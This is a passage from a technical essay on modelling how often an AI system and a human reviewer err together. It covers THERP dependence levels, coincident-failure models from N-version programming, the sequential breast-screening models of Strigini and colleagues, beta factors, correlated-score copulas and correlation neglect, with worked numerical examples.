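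However, the group with the software may have been stricter about recalls, as noted earlier. If these readers would have had half the odds of recalling any given woman even without the software, *d* drops to about 30% for unmarked cancers and about 6% for unmarked healthy women, so the two values no longer agree.

The two values for Kim and colleagues are harder to compare because one comes from needless follow-up of the AI's false marks and the other from missed aneurysms. The result also depends on the measure chosen. The share of patients whom readers correctly cleared was 79% both with and without the AI, so using that measure would make *d* after wrong advice zero.

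The study by Dratsch and colleagues can't test the copying model because it has no unaided error rates. If the mammograms with wrong advice were no harder than those with correct advice, the model makes *d* equal to the gap between the error rates with wrong and correct advice, which is 60 points for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones. It would also put their unaided error rates at about 50% and 28%. But two unknowns can always fit two numbers, so the fit doesn't show whether the radiologists copied at random.

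### Copying when unsure

Reviewers whose two values differ may just know when a task is beyond their ability, so the difference doesn't prove that they can recognise bad advice.

Suppose a reviewer copies the AI whenever they feel unsure and never otherwise. They feel unsure about 60% of the answers they would get wrong and 15% of those they would get right. Wrong advice then spoils 15% of their right answers, and right advice repairs 60% of their wrong ones. With the bowel study's mix of cases, this reviewer would end up wrong 19% of the time, which beats both the AI and the unaided endoscopists and is close to what the endoscopists achieved. Yet the reviewer never considers whether the advice is any good. (The 60% and 15% are invented to resemble the bowel study, so the match is no evidence that endoscopists work like this.)

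Similarly, the quiz teams nearly always adopted an AI's suggestion when they were unsure but rarely gave up a correct answer. Their dependence was nearly complete on some questions and near zero on others, so an average would describe hardly any of the questions.

The value also varies between reviewers. For the false marks in the aneurysm study, *d* is 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 5% for the moderately experienced and −11% for the very experienced. These figures are crude because each group had only three readers, but a single level for all radiologists would be wrong for most of them.

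Even with the same readers and X-rays, *d* can change with how the advice appears. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file, and in another had the AI draw a box around any suspicious area. For missed cancers, *d* was 31% with neither change, 25% when the results would not be kept and 18% with the box. Only the drop with the box was statistically significant, and that session always came last, so practice may explain some of it. THERP's guidelines on time, place and function would assign the same dependence level to all three sessions.

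Mishra and colleagues found an effect of display that does look like a change in *d*. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People still followed the advice more when they could see that the sources agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing the sources disagree made no difference. A higher *d* would fairly summarize the effect of seeing agreement, but only for the cars on which the sources agreed. Models that let the probabilities vary from case to case handle this better than models with a single dependence level.

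### Values of *d* that can't occur, and values below zero

Even a correctly chosen level can contradict other things the analyst knows. If the AI errs on 5% of cases and the analyst holds the reviewer's overall error rate at 1%, both can err on at most 1% of cases. The probability that the reviewer errs when the AI does is then at most 1% ÷ 5% = 20%. The high level gives 50.5% and the complete level 100%, so neither is possible. The largest *d* consistent with these error rates is about 19%.

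Herberger and Boring give a more extreme example, in which the first event happens 70% of the time and the second happens 4% of the time. The probability of the second event given the first can't exceed 5.7%, but even THERP's low dependence level gives 8.8%.

With AI advice, the limit applies to the error rate of the final decisions rather than the reviewer's unaided error rate, because wrong advice can make the reviewer err more often. Suppose a hospital follows up its patients and finds that 1% of final decisions were wrong. The AI's wrong advice then can't be misleading the hospital's reviewers more than 20% of the time, however persuasive the AI seemed in a laboratory. This is a simple check on any estimate of *q*(wrong), but the follow-up must also find the cases where the AI and the reviewer were both wrong.

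Herberger and Boring propose a scale that stays within the limit. Their high level is halfway between independence and the maximum possible, the intermediate level is halfway between independence and the high level, and the low level is halfway between independence and the intermediate level. With error rates of 5% and 1%, these come to 10.5%, 5.8% and 3.4%. The scale suits an AI and a reviewer who work separately, but the halving is as arbitrary as THERP's choice of values and has no more data behind it.

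Their scale also covers failures that make the next failure less likely, which Swain and Guttmann left out of THERP because they thought such failures were rare. The negative values of *d* after wrong advice suggest that the effect may be fairly common with AI advice. Something other than the AI might explain those values, but THERP rules them out in advance, and Yang and Park do the same by replacing negative estimates with zero.

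### A scale for rare errors

Using one *d* for both branches does little harm in a nuclear plant study. After a success on the first task, high dependence lowers THERP's usual error probability from 0.3% to 0.15%, a change too small to matter in almost any such study. Swain and Guttmann themselves point out that the level makes little difference on the success path when people succeed at least 99% of the time.

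The endoscopists' first diagnoses were wrong 14% of the time even when the AI was right. Moving from zero to high dependence would lower that to 7%, which changes the overall error rate a lot because the AI is right on most cases. A mistake too small to matter for valves can therefore change whether a hospital buys the software.

THERP less clearly excludes an AI as the first "task". Swain and Guttmann say that dependence can exist between system events and people's reactions to them, and an AI's wrong answer could count as a system event. But their guidelines for choosing a level are about human actions, and their three-valve example assumes zero dependence between equipment failures and human failures. An analyst who applies the scheme to AI advice is extending it beyond its intended use, as with the NRC's newer model.

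### What a level is still good for

A defender of THERP could accept all of this and reply that the handbook never recommended this use. It recommends data over the model and, in doubtful cases, the higher level of dependence over the lower. It also allows different levels for different kinds of error. Swain and Guttmann's own model of valve operations assumes zero dependence for several errors of commission but often higher levels for omissions. Without data, analysts who don't assign a level usually assume independence. A screening tool can be acceptable even if it misdescribes how people think, as long as it doesn't badly understate the risk.

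High dependence does quite well on that standard. Starting from *k*(wrong), it predicts a final error rate of 74% in the bowel study, where the actual rate was 58%. For the cancers the AI missed in the study by Taib and colleagues, it predicts 64%, against an actual 61%. Its predictions are too low in a few places, such as the needless follow-ups by inexperienced radiologists (67% against 73%). The largest shortfall in the table is for false alarms in the chest X-ray study, where it predicts 76% and the radiologists reached 86%. Moderate dependence would be much less safe, because it predicts that Taib's readers would miss only 39% of the cancers the AI missed, when they actually missed 61%.

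The inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues might be a worse exception. They were wrong 80% of the time after wrong advice, but high dependence predicts only 60% if they would have got 20% of those mammograms wrong alone. Nearly all of these studies are about medical images, so they give little support for using the high level on court files or code.

The dependence level shouldn't carry over to cases where the AI is right, because a higher *d* makes the system look better in those cases. A more cautious analyst would assume that right advice doesn't help the reviewer and leave the unaided error rate unchanged. In the running example, high dependence after wrong advice and zero after right advice put joint failure at 3.1% and the overall error rate at 12%. With high dependence for both, the overall rate would be 7.5%, well below the true 10%.

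Using a separate value of *d* for each branch and each kind of error removes much of the misfit. But two baselines and two values of *d* reproduce the four measured rates by construction, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. The negative values of *d* also still lie outside THERP's range.

The rewriting might help carry a result over to new cases. Take the improved AI from earlier, which errs on 3.4% of cases, all of them hard. The unaided reviewer gets 30% of those wrong. If wrong advice still spoils 36% of right answers, *q*(wrong) becomes 55% and joint failure 1.9%. That is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that people give up right answers as readily on hard cases as on easy ones, and that they don't trust the AI more once it improves. The chest X-ray study gives some reason for doubt. There, *d* was 31% for missed cancers and 71% for false alarms, but wrong advice raised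 the error rate by a similar number of percentage points in both (30 and 35). Adding a fixed number of points would have carried over better, though this could easily be a coincidence in a study with 12 wrong pieces of advice.

An analyst modeling AI advice should keep *d* as a number but mostly drop the five levels. If a reader study is available, the analyst should report its *d* for wrong advice, with the uncertainty, and use the measured rate for right advice. Without a reader study, the high level is a defensible starting point for the wrong-advice branch, but it needs a range around it. The positive values for wrong advice in the table run from 12% to 71%, which puts joint failure in the running example between 1.6% and 3.9%.

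## Coincident-failure models from software diversity

A single value of *d* can't describe a reviewer whose chance of error changes from case to case. In the 1980s, software engineers built models in which the chance of error could vary. They were studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. Supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently, so two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million. People now multiply the error rates of an AI and its reviewer in the same way.

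### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

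Of the 27 programs, 23 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so studying at the same university can't be the whole explanation.

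The published counts also cover pairs of programs, which are closer to the situation of an AI and a reviewer. On average, a program failed on 702 inputs in a million, and two different programs picked at random both failed on 13. Independence would predict 0.5, the square of the average failure rate, so joint failure was about 26 times as frequent as predicted. Even so, the second program succeeded on more than 98% of the inputs where the first failed. Its 1.8% failure rate on those inputs is below the 5% that THERP's low dependence level would give.

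Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, checked for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

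The experiment covers one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to other programs. They also say N-version programming may still be worth using, as long as nobody calculates its reliability by assuming independence. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

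Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They paired 23 combinations of agent and model with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they failed independently. This looks milder than the 1986 result partly because one very poor program accounts for most of the 115. Without it, the expected number drops to about 30, while at least 419 joint failures remain.

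Many of the agents made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough. Changing the company, the model or the programming language often made no difference. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

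### Variation in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Their model starts with every program that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which later writers call the *difficulty* of the input. Writing a program is then like drawing one at random from this population, and two isolated teams make two independent draws.

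On a given input, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall rate is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the estimate from multiplying the average failure rates, and the variance is the error in that estimate. Since a variance can't be negative, multiplying underestimates joint failure in this model unless all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult.

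Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example with five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

The average difficulty is 0.0058. Squaring it gives 0.0000336, or one joint failure in about 30,000 runs. The average of the squared difficulties is 0.0037, or one in 270. Nearly all the failures come from inputs 3 and 4, on which most programs fail.

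Dividing the formula by the mean gives the conditional error probability:

P(second fails, given first failed) = mean of θ + variance of θ / mean of θ

In the example, the second program has a 64% chance of failing when the first has failed, compared with an average failure rate of 0.58%. Neither program affects the other, but a failure of the first is evidence that the input is hard. This conditional failure rate corresponds to *k*(wrong), the reviewer's unaided error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong.

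The population of possible programs is hypothetical, so nobody can measure θ for a new software project. The formula also describes an average pair, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three-program voting systems built from the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were less reliable than some single programs.

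Human reviewers form a real population. If a hospital has 20 radiologists, the difficulty of an X-ray is the share of them who would misread it, and the hospital can estimate that share by having several of them read it. The model may therefore be more useful for human reviewers than it was for software.

### Two difficulty functions

An AI and a person aren't two draws from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two parties find different things difficult. They had in mind teams whose managers make them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Write θ(AI) and θ(reviewer) for the two difficulty functions. On a given case, both parties fail with probability θ(AI) × θ(reviewer), and averaging over cases gives

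P(both fail) = mean of θ(AI) × mean of θ(reviewer) + covariance of the two

In the running example, a fifth of the cases are hard. The AI errs on 17% of the hard cases and 2% of the rest, and the unaided reviewer errs on 30% and 5%. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.17 − 0.02) × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.006, which is the excess joint error of 0.6 percentage points found earlier.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the reviewer errs on only 5% of the cases that are hard for the AI and on 11.25% of the rest. The reviewer's average error rate is still 10%, but the joint failure rate falls to 0.35%, below the 0.5% expected under independence.

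Littlewood and Miller found that the difficulty functions were positively correlated in Knight and Leveson's data and negatively correlated in data from another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call this other experiment rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. In the studies of people and AI working separately, joint errors usually exceeded the number expected by chance, which gives little reason to disagree.

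A low covariance isn't the only thing to look for in a partner. Take a second AI that is as accurate as the first in the running example, and let their errors be independent within the hard and easy groups. The two would fail together on 0.2 × 0.17² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the AI and the reviewer. The second AI finds the same cases hard, but it makes fewer errors than the reviewer. (The 0.6% is probably optimistic, because real AI models often share errors for reasons that two groups don't capture.)

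### Independence given the case

Both formulas assume that, on any given case, the two parties fail independently. This is a reasonable idealisation when they work separately, but it no longer holds when the reviewer sees the advice.

On the hard cases, the AI errs 17% of the time and the unaided reviewer 30%, so if they work separately, both err on 5.1% of these cases. If wrong advice leads the reviewer to err on 36% of the cases they would otherwise get right, the reviewer errs on 55% of the hard cases where the AI is wrong, and both err on 9.4% of all hard cases. Covariance between the original difficulty functions cannot explain this increase, because it arises within a group of equally hard cases.

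Many AI systems give the same answer whenever they see the same case, so their difficulty on each exact case is either 0 or 1. The AI's and the reviewer's errors are then automatically independent given the case, even if the reviewer copies every answer. But the formula should use the reviewer's difficulty with the AI's advice, which can't be measured in an experiment without advice. For example, a radiologist who misreads a certain X-ray 30% of the time alone might misread it 55% of the time with wrong advice.

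### A model of separate detection

Strigini and colleagues tried to keep the separation when they modelled breast-screening software. According to its designers, the software should only draw attention to features that a radiologist might overlook. Ideally the radiologist first reads the X-ray without the software's marks, then looks at the marks and examines anything new with the same care.

Their *parallel-detection* model follows this procedure for patients who have cancer. It divides the radiologist's work into noticing a suspicious feature and judging what it is. It's enough for either the software or the radiologist to notice the cancer, but only the radiologist judges it:

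P(missed cancer) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the radiologist misjudges it)

The same cancers may be hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect, so the probability that both miss a cancer is again the product of their individual miss probabilities plus a covariance.

Suppose the software overlooks 10% of cancers, the radiologist overlooks 20%, and the radiologist misjudges 15% of the cancers that either one notices. Alone, the radiologist misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32%. With the software and no covariance, the radiologist misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 17%. A covariance of three percentage points raises this to 19%. Most of the cancers missed with the software are noticed but misjudged, and the software doesn't lower the rate of misjudgment.

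Strigini and colleagues rejected the model even though it matches the intended procedure. Radiologists may not notice features and judge them in separate steps, so an experimenter has no clear way to measure an error rate for each. The covariance may also be impossible to estimate. The model holds only if radiologists search just as carefully when they know the software will help, and judge a feature the same way whether they or the software noticed it.

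Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, examined 5,839 written reports by the 50 readers in the British trial of computer-aided detection software. Readers were more likely to call a lesion malignant when they could see the software's mark on it. This included many lesions they had also considered without the software, which suggests that the marks affected judgment as well as attention. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers were less likely to notice it or to think it malignant.

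The same reports show a problem with counting errors by patient. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had picked out a harmless feature instead of the cancer. The share was similar with and without the software.

### The sequential model

The model that Strigini and colleagues adopted instead makes no assumption about how the advice affects the radiologist. The software goes first, and the radiologist sees its output together with the X-ray. The analyst sorts the cancers into classes and records how often the radiologist misses a cancer after the software has missed it and after the software has found it:

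P(missed cancer) = sum over classes of P(class) × [P(AI right) × *q*(right) + P(AI wrong) × *q*(wrong)]

This is the earlier event tree with a separate set of probabilities for each class. "System failure" here means any cancer the radiologist misses, including those the software marked correctly.

Their example has two classes. The values are invented, but Strigini and colleagues consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

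| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Radiologist misses, after the software missed | 18% | 90% |
| Radiologist misses, after the software succeeded | 14% | 40% |

Radiologists miss 0.143 of the easy cancers and 0.605 of the difficult ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of easy and difficult cancers gives a system failure probability of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. Only the case mix differs between the two. Joint failures depend even more on the case mix, because most of them involve difficult cancers. These failures occur on 8.4% of all cancers in the trial and 4.8% in the field.

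Now suppose the developers can make the software miss ten times fewer cancers in one of the two classes.

| | Software misses, field | System failure, trial | System failure, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current software | 10.4% | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 0.198 | 0.171 |

In a test of the software alone, the version that is better on easy cancers would score higher. But that version hardly helps patients, because radiologists find most easy cancers whether or not the software marks them. A hospital that compares products only by their accuracy could therefore buy the version that helps patients less.

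### The index t(x) and the floor

To explain the result, Strigini and colleagues define an index for each class:

*t*(*x*) = *q*(wrong) − *q*(right), within class *x*

It is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. The formula for system failure then becomes

P(missed cancer) = sum over classes of P(class) × [*q*(right) + P(AI wrong) × *t*(*x*)]

The benefit of improving the software on one class of cancers is that class's share of all cancers, times the reduction in the software's miss rate, times *t*. In the field, this is 0.9 × 0.063 × 0.04 = 0.002 for easy cancers and 0.1 × 0.369 × 0.50 = 0.018 for difficult ones. The benefit is about eight times as large for difficult cancers, even though they are one ninth as common.

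The formula also implies a lower limit on system failure unless the radiologists change. If the software never missed a cancer, the term with *t* would disappear, but radiologists would still miss some correctly marked cancers. System failure in the field would then be 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166. Since the current figure is 0.189, even perfect software would remove only about one eighth of the misses.

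This floor applies to all wrong final decisions. Joint failure has no such floor, because it disappears if the AI is never wrong.

*t* is not a reliable measure of the advice's influence, because it doesn't include an unaided error rate. If radiologists distrust the software and ignore it completely, *t* is zero, but they may do exactly as well as they would alone or slightly worse because the marks distract them. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues is an overall version of *t* and has the same weakness.

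Averaging over the classes gives the final equation:

P(missed cancer) = mean of *q*(right) + *p* × mean of *t* + covariance of the AI's error rate and *t*

For the field, this is 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 + 0.014 = 0.189. Using only the averages would leave out the covariance and give 0.175. The covariance is larger than the product before it because the software fails most often on the cancers where *t* is highest. The equation implies that developers should focus on reasonably common cases with a high *t*.

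### Hidden difficulty and changing behaviour

That advice depends on how well the classes are chosen, because a class that mixes easier and harder cancers can produce a high *t* even if the software has no influence. The example can show how this mixing would affect the predictions.

Suppose the difficult class contains two groups, and radiologists ignore the software in both. In the harder group, which is 54% of the class, the software misses 71% of cancers and radiologists miss 95%. In the other group, the software misses 6% and radiologists miss 20%. A trial that combined the groups would report almost exactly the miss rates in the table: 41% for the software, and for radiologists, 90% when the software misses the cancer and 40% when it marks it. The model would then predict that making the software ten times better on difficult cancers lowers system failure in the field to 0.171. System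 failure would actually stay at 0.189 because the radiologists ignore the software's marks.

Strigini and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that "coherence index" may be a safer name for *t* than "importance index". Narrower classes would help, but each needs enough cases.

The classes may also need to account for who is reading. In the British trial, the errors of the readers and the software were strongly correlated, and the software had no significant effect on average. But Alberdi and colleagues report that, with the software, easy cancers became easier to detect and difficult ones became harder. The less sensitive readers detected more of the easy cancers, while the most sensitive readers detected fewer of the difficult ones. A *t* averaged over all readers would hide this, and a hospital with unusually good radiologists could do worse than the trial suggests. The analysis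 was exploratory, though, so it is better used as a reason to check for this pattern than as a source of numbers.

Every prediction above keeps *q*(right) and *q*(wrong) fixed while the software improves, but radiologists who notice the improvement could become less attentive. Strigini and colleagues think this may matter less for missed cancers because they are so rare. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, a radiologist will see about six misses in 10,000 screenings, too few to notice a trend.

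The improvement on difficult cancers lowers system failure by 1.8 percentage points, but that benefit would be gone if radiologists' miss rate on cancers the software marked correctly then rose by just two percentage points. A tenfold reduction in the software's failure rate is also a large change, and Strigini and colleagues say the model is a good guide only for small ones.

They defend the model against the possible objection that only trials in realistic conditions are worth having. Such trials may be infeasible, they reply, whereas the model lets an analyst use whatever is known about how people react. This seems right as long as the analyst tries several values for the reaction, because a single prediction from fixed values would look more certain than it is.

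### Several checks and shared influences

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to several checks on one piece of work. It replaces the inputs with the faults in a program, and defines difficulty as the chance that a checking method misses a given fault. Using the same method twice then leaves more faults than squaring its average miss rate would predict, because the faults that survive the first check tend to be harder to detect.

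These models can be applied to an AI's errors instead of software faults. In the running example, 68% of the AI's errors are on hard cases. One unaided reviewer misses 30% of those errors and 5% of the rest, or 22% overall. Two reviewers working separately both miss 0.68 × 0.30² + 0.32 × 0.05² = 6.2% of the errors, whereas squaring 22% gives 4.8%. The second reviewer misses 28% of the errors that got past the first, and a third would miss 30% of what remained. A different kind of check could do better than another reviewer if it is good at catching the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

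All the models so far treat the development of the two parties as isolated. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, drop this assumption. They add *common influences*, which are uncertain events that affect how both programs turn out, such as a correction to the specification or a shortened deadline. The joint failure rate then has three parts:

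P(both fail) = product of the mean failure rates + covariance of difficulty across cases + average covariance due to common influences

An influence that the analyst knows about, such as a textbook that everyone used, is part of the difficulty functions and adds nothing to the last term. That term covers influences whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose an AI's developers and its reviewers all rely on one new guideline, which has an even chance of being misleading about a certain type of case. If it is misleading, the AI and an unaided reviewer each err on 30% of those cases. If it is not, they each err on 10%. Each therefore has an average error rate of 20%, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 4%. But the expected rate is (0.30² + 0.10²)/2 = 5%, even if the AI and the reviewer never see each other's answers.

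Salako and Strigini prove that when an influence pushes both parties in the same direction, replacing it with two independent influences of the same kind can't increase expected joint failure. In the example, two guidelines written separately, each with an even chance of being misleading, would bring the rate back to 4%. Removing the guideline instead might not help, because the AI and the reviewer could both become less accurate without it.

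Isolating software teams from each other also has disadvantages. If one team finds an error in the specification, telling the other may prevent a failure in both programs, but it may also spread the first team's misunderstandings. Salako and Strigini give no general rule for whether letting one team advise the other reduces joint failure. They say it depends on the probabilities in the particular project. Similarly, showing an AI's answer to a reviewer may prevent some of the reviewer's errors but may also pass on the AI's.

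## Modelling shared evidence and correlated judgments

Difficulty functions describe how often the AI and the reviewer err on each kind of case, but they don't explain why the two struggle with the same cases. One reason is that the AI and the reviewer rely on the same evidence, such as a blurred X-ray or an incomplete patient history. Some models describe the dependence with one number and leave out its cause. Others use what each party knows to calculate how often both will be wrong, even after the reviewer has seen the advice.

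### The beta factor

Engineers who study *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several components at once, often use the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose two identical pumps each fail on 0.1% of demands, and the beta factor is 10%. A shared cause then disables both on 0.01% of demands. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.0001%, a hundred times too low.

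Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to an AI that audits another AI. With some probability *c*, a shared cause makes both miss a fault, and otherwise they miss it independently. If the AI and the reviewer have different leftover error rates, *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*

An analyst with the four counts from a study of separate readings can find *c* by dividing the excess joint error by the share of cases that both get right. In the running example, 0.6% ÷ 86.1% gives the 0.7% shared cause mentioned earlier.

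When the AI and the reviewer have different error rates, no single beta factor fits both. The shared cause, at 0.7% of cases, accounts for 14% of the AI's errors but only 7% of the reviewer's, so an analyst who applied the 14% to the reviewer's error rate would double the estimate of the shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 0.90 for an auditor built on the same model as the AI it checks. Applied to a reviewer with a 10% error rate, that value would put the shared cause at 9% of cases, which is impossible because the AI errs on only 5%.

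If the analyst defines the beta factor as a share of the AI's errors, the reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong is β + (1 − β) × *b*. This is THERP's equation with β in place of *d*, so it has the same weaknesses.

Published values are also a poor guide when the checker is a person. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. They derive a much higher value, 0.46, from a panel of nine AI judges whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. In the Stockholm study of head scans, the formula for *c* attributes 34% of Aidoc's missed bleeds and 24% of the radiologists' to a shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander score dependence by listing shared components, such as the model and its tools. A person shares none of these with the AI, but Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge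 that hard cases would still cause joint misses.

The model also implies that adding reviewers subject to the same shared cause can never reduce joint failure below *c*. Counts from pairs can't confirm this, because cases that vary smoothly in difficulty could produce the same counts even if there were no case that everyone misses.

### Correlated scores

In *signal detection theory*, a standard model of perception, an observer forms a noisy internal score for each case and answers "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. If two observers judge the same X-rays, their scores may be correlated even among patients who all have the disease.

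*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a convenient version of this idea, the *Gaussian copula*, for groups of language models. Each model's score is

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

where both parts are random draws from a standard normal distribution. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match its measured error rate. The correlation ρ can then vary without changing anyone's error rate.

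The next table gives the results for a correlation of 0.4 between two parties with equal error rates.

| Error rate of each | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, correlation 0.4 | Ratio | Second wrong, given first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 22% | 1.4 | 56% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.94% | 3.8 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.087% | 8.7 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0029% | 29 | 2.9% |

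As errors become rarer, the same correlation multiplies joint failure by a larger factor, even though the probability that the second party fails given that the first has failed goes down. The beta factor model instead keeps a fixed share of errors in common. A beta factor of 20% matches the table's 10% row, but at error rates of 0.1% it predicts joint failure in 0.02% of cases, seven times as often as the copula. Data from a study with 10% error rates can't be used to choose between the two models, so anyone extrapolating from it to rare errors should try both.

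In the running example, a correlation of about 0.26 reproduces the 1.1% joint failure rate, but one free number can always match one rate.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had more data to fit in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They collected 28,997 judgments, with confidence ratings, from 145 people on 4,800 distorted images, and ran five image classifiers on the same images. The correlation between hidden scores was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and again learns the correlation from data.

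Steyvers and colleagues also derive when a person and a machine make a better pair than two people or two machines. If the correlation is 0.4 between person and machine and 0.7 between two people, their formula implies that a machine with about 79% of the first person's ability to separate right labels from wrong ones is a better partner than an equally good second person. A lower correlation usually makes the pair more accurate, but a higher one can help when one member is far better than the other, because the weaker member's score then mostly measures the noise they share, which a good statistical method can subtract.

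However, an algorithm combined the answers in this study, and nobody saw anyone else's. The 0.4 therefore measures shared difficulty, and the accuracy of the pairs does not show how a reviewer would respond to the advice.

Another reason to treat missed cancers and false alarms separately is that one correlation may not be enough for both. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the correlations between AI judges separately for good and bad pieces of work and finds that they can differ.

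Correlation also changes how much a reviewer can learn from several AIs that agree. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time when they err independently, but only 70% of the time when they always give the same answer. The reviewer can't tell which case applies from the agreement alone. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) simulates the cases in between with a Gaussian copula and finds that panels can be unanimously wrong more often than independence predicts. The paper has no data on real panels.

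### Counting shared evidence twice

A correlation can't show what the reviewer does with the advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, starting from the evidence. The task is to estimate an unknown number from many small pieces of evidence, called *cues*. Each cue equals the truth plus independent noise. The reviewer averages the cues they have, and the AI averages its own and reports the result.

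The model measures information by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Each extra cue adds the same amount of precision. The symbols are:

- τ₀, the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case
- τH, the precision of the reviewer's cues
- τA, the precision of the AI's cues
- λ, the *overlap*, which is the share of the AI's cues that the reviewer already has

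The reviewer in this model knows how accurate the AI is but treats its evidence as entirely new, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. They take an average of the prior estimate, their own estimate and the AI's, weighted by precision. Writing *T* for τ₀ + τH + τA, the average squared error is

loss = 1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*²

If the AI's cues were all new, the loss would equal the first term. The second term arises because the noise in the shared cues enters the final estimate twice. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the reviewer alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone.

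Suppose τ₀ is 1 and the reviewer has 30 cues with a total precision of 1, including two thirds of the AI's cues. The table shows how the results change as the AI gains cues.

| AI's cues (shared) | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Reviewer who counts twice | Best use of the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (6) | **0.500** | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 30 (20) | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.455 |
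| 42 (28) | 0.500 | **0.417** | 0.456 | 0.415 |

Bold marks the lowest loss among the first three options. The weak AI raises the reviewer's loss, the middle one lowers it, and the strongest has a lower loss without the reviewer.

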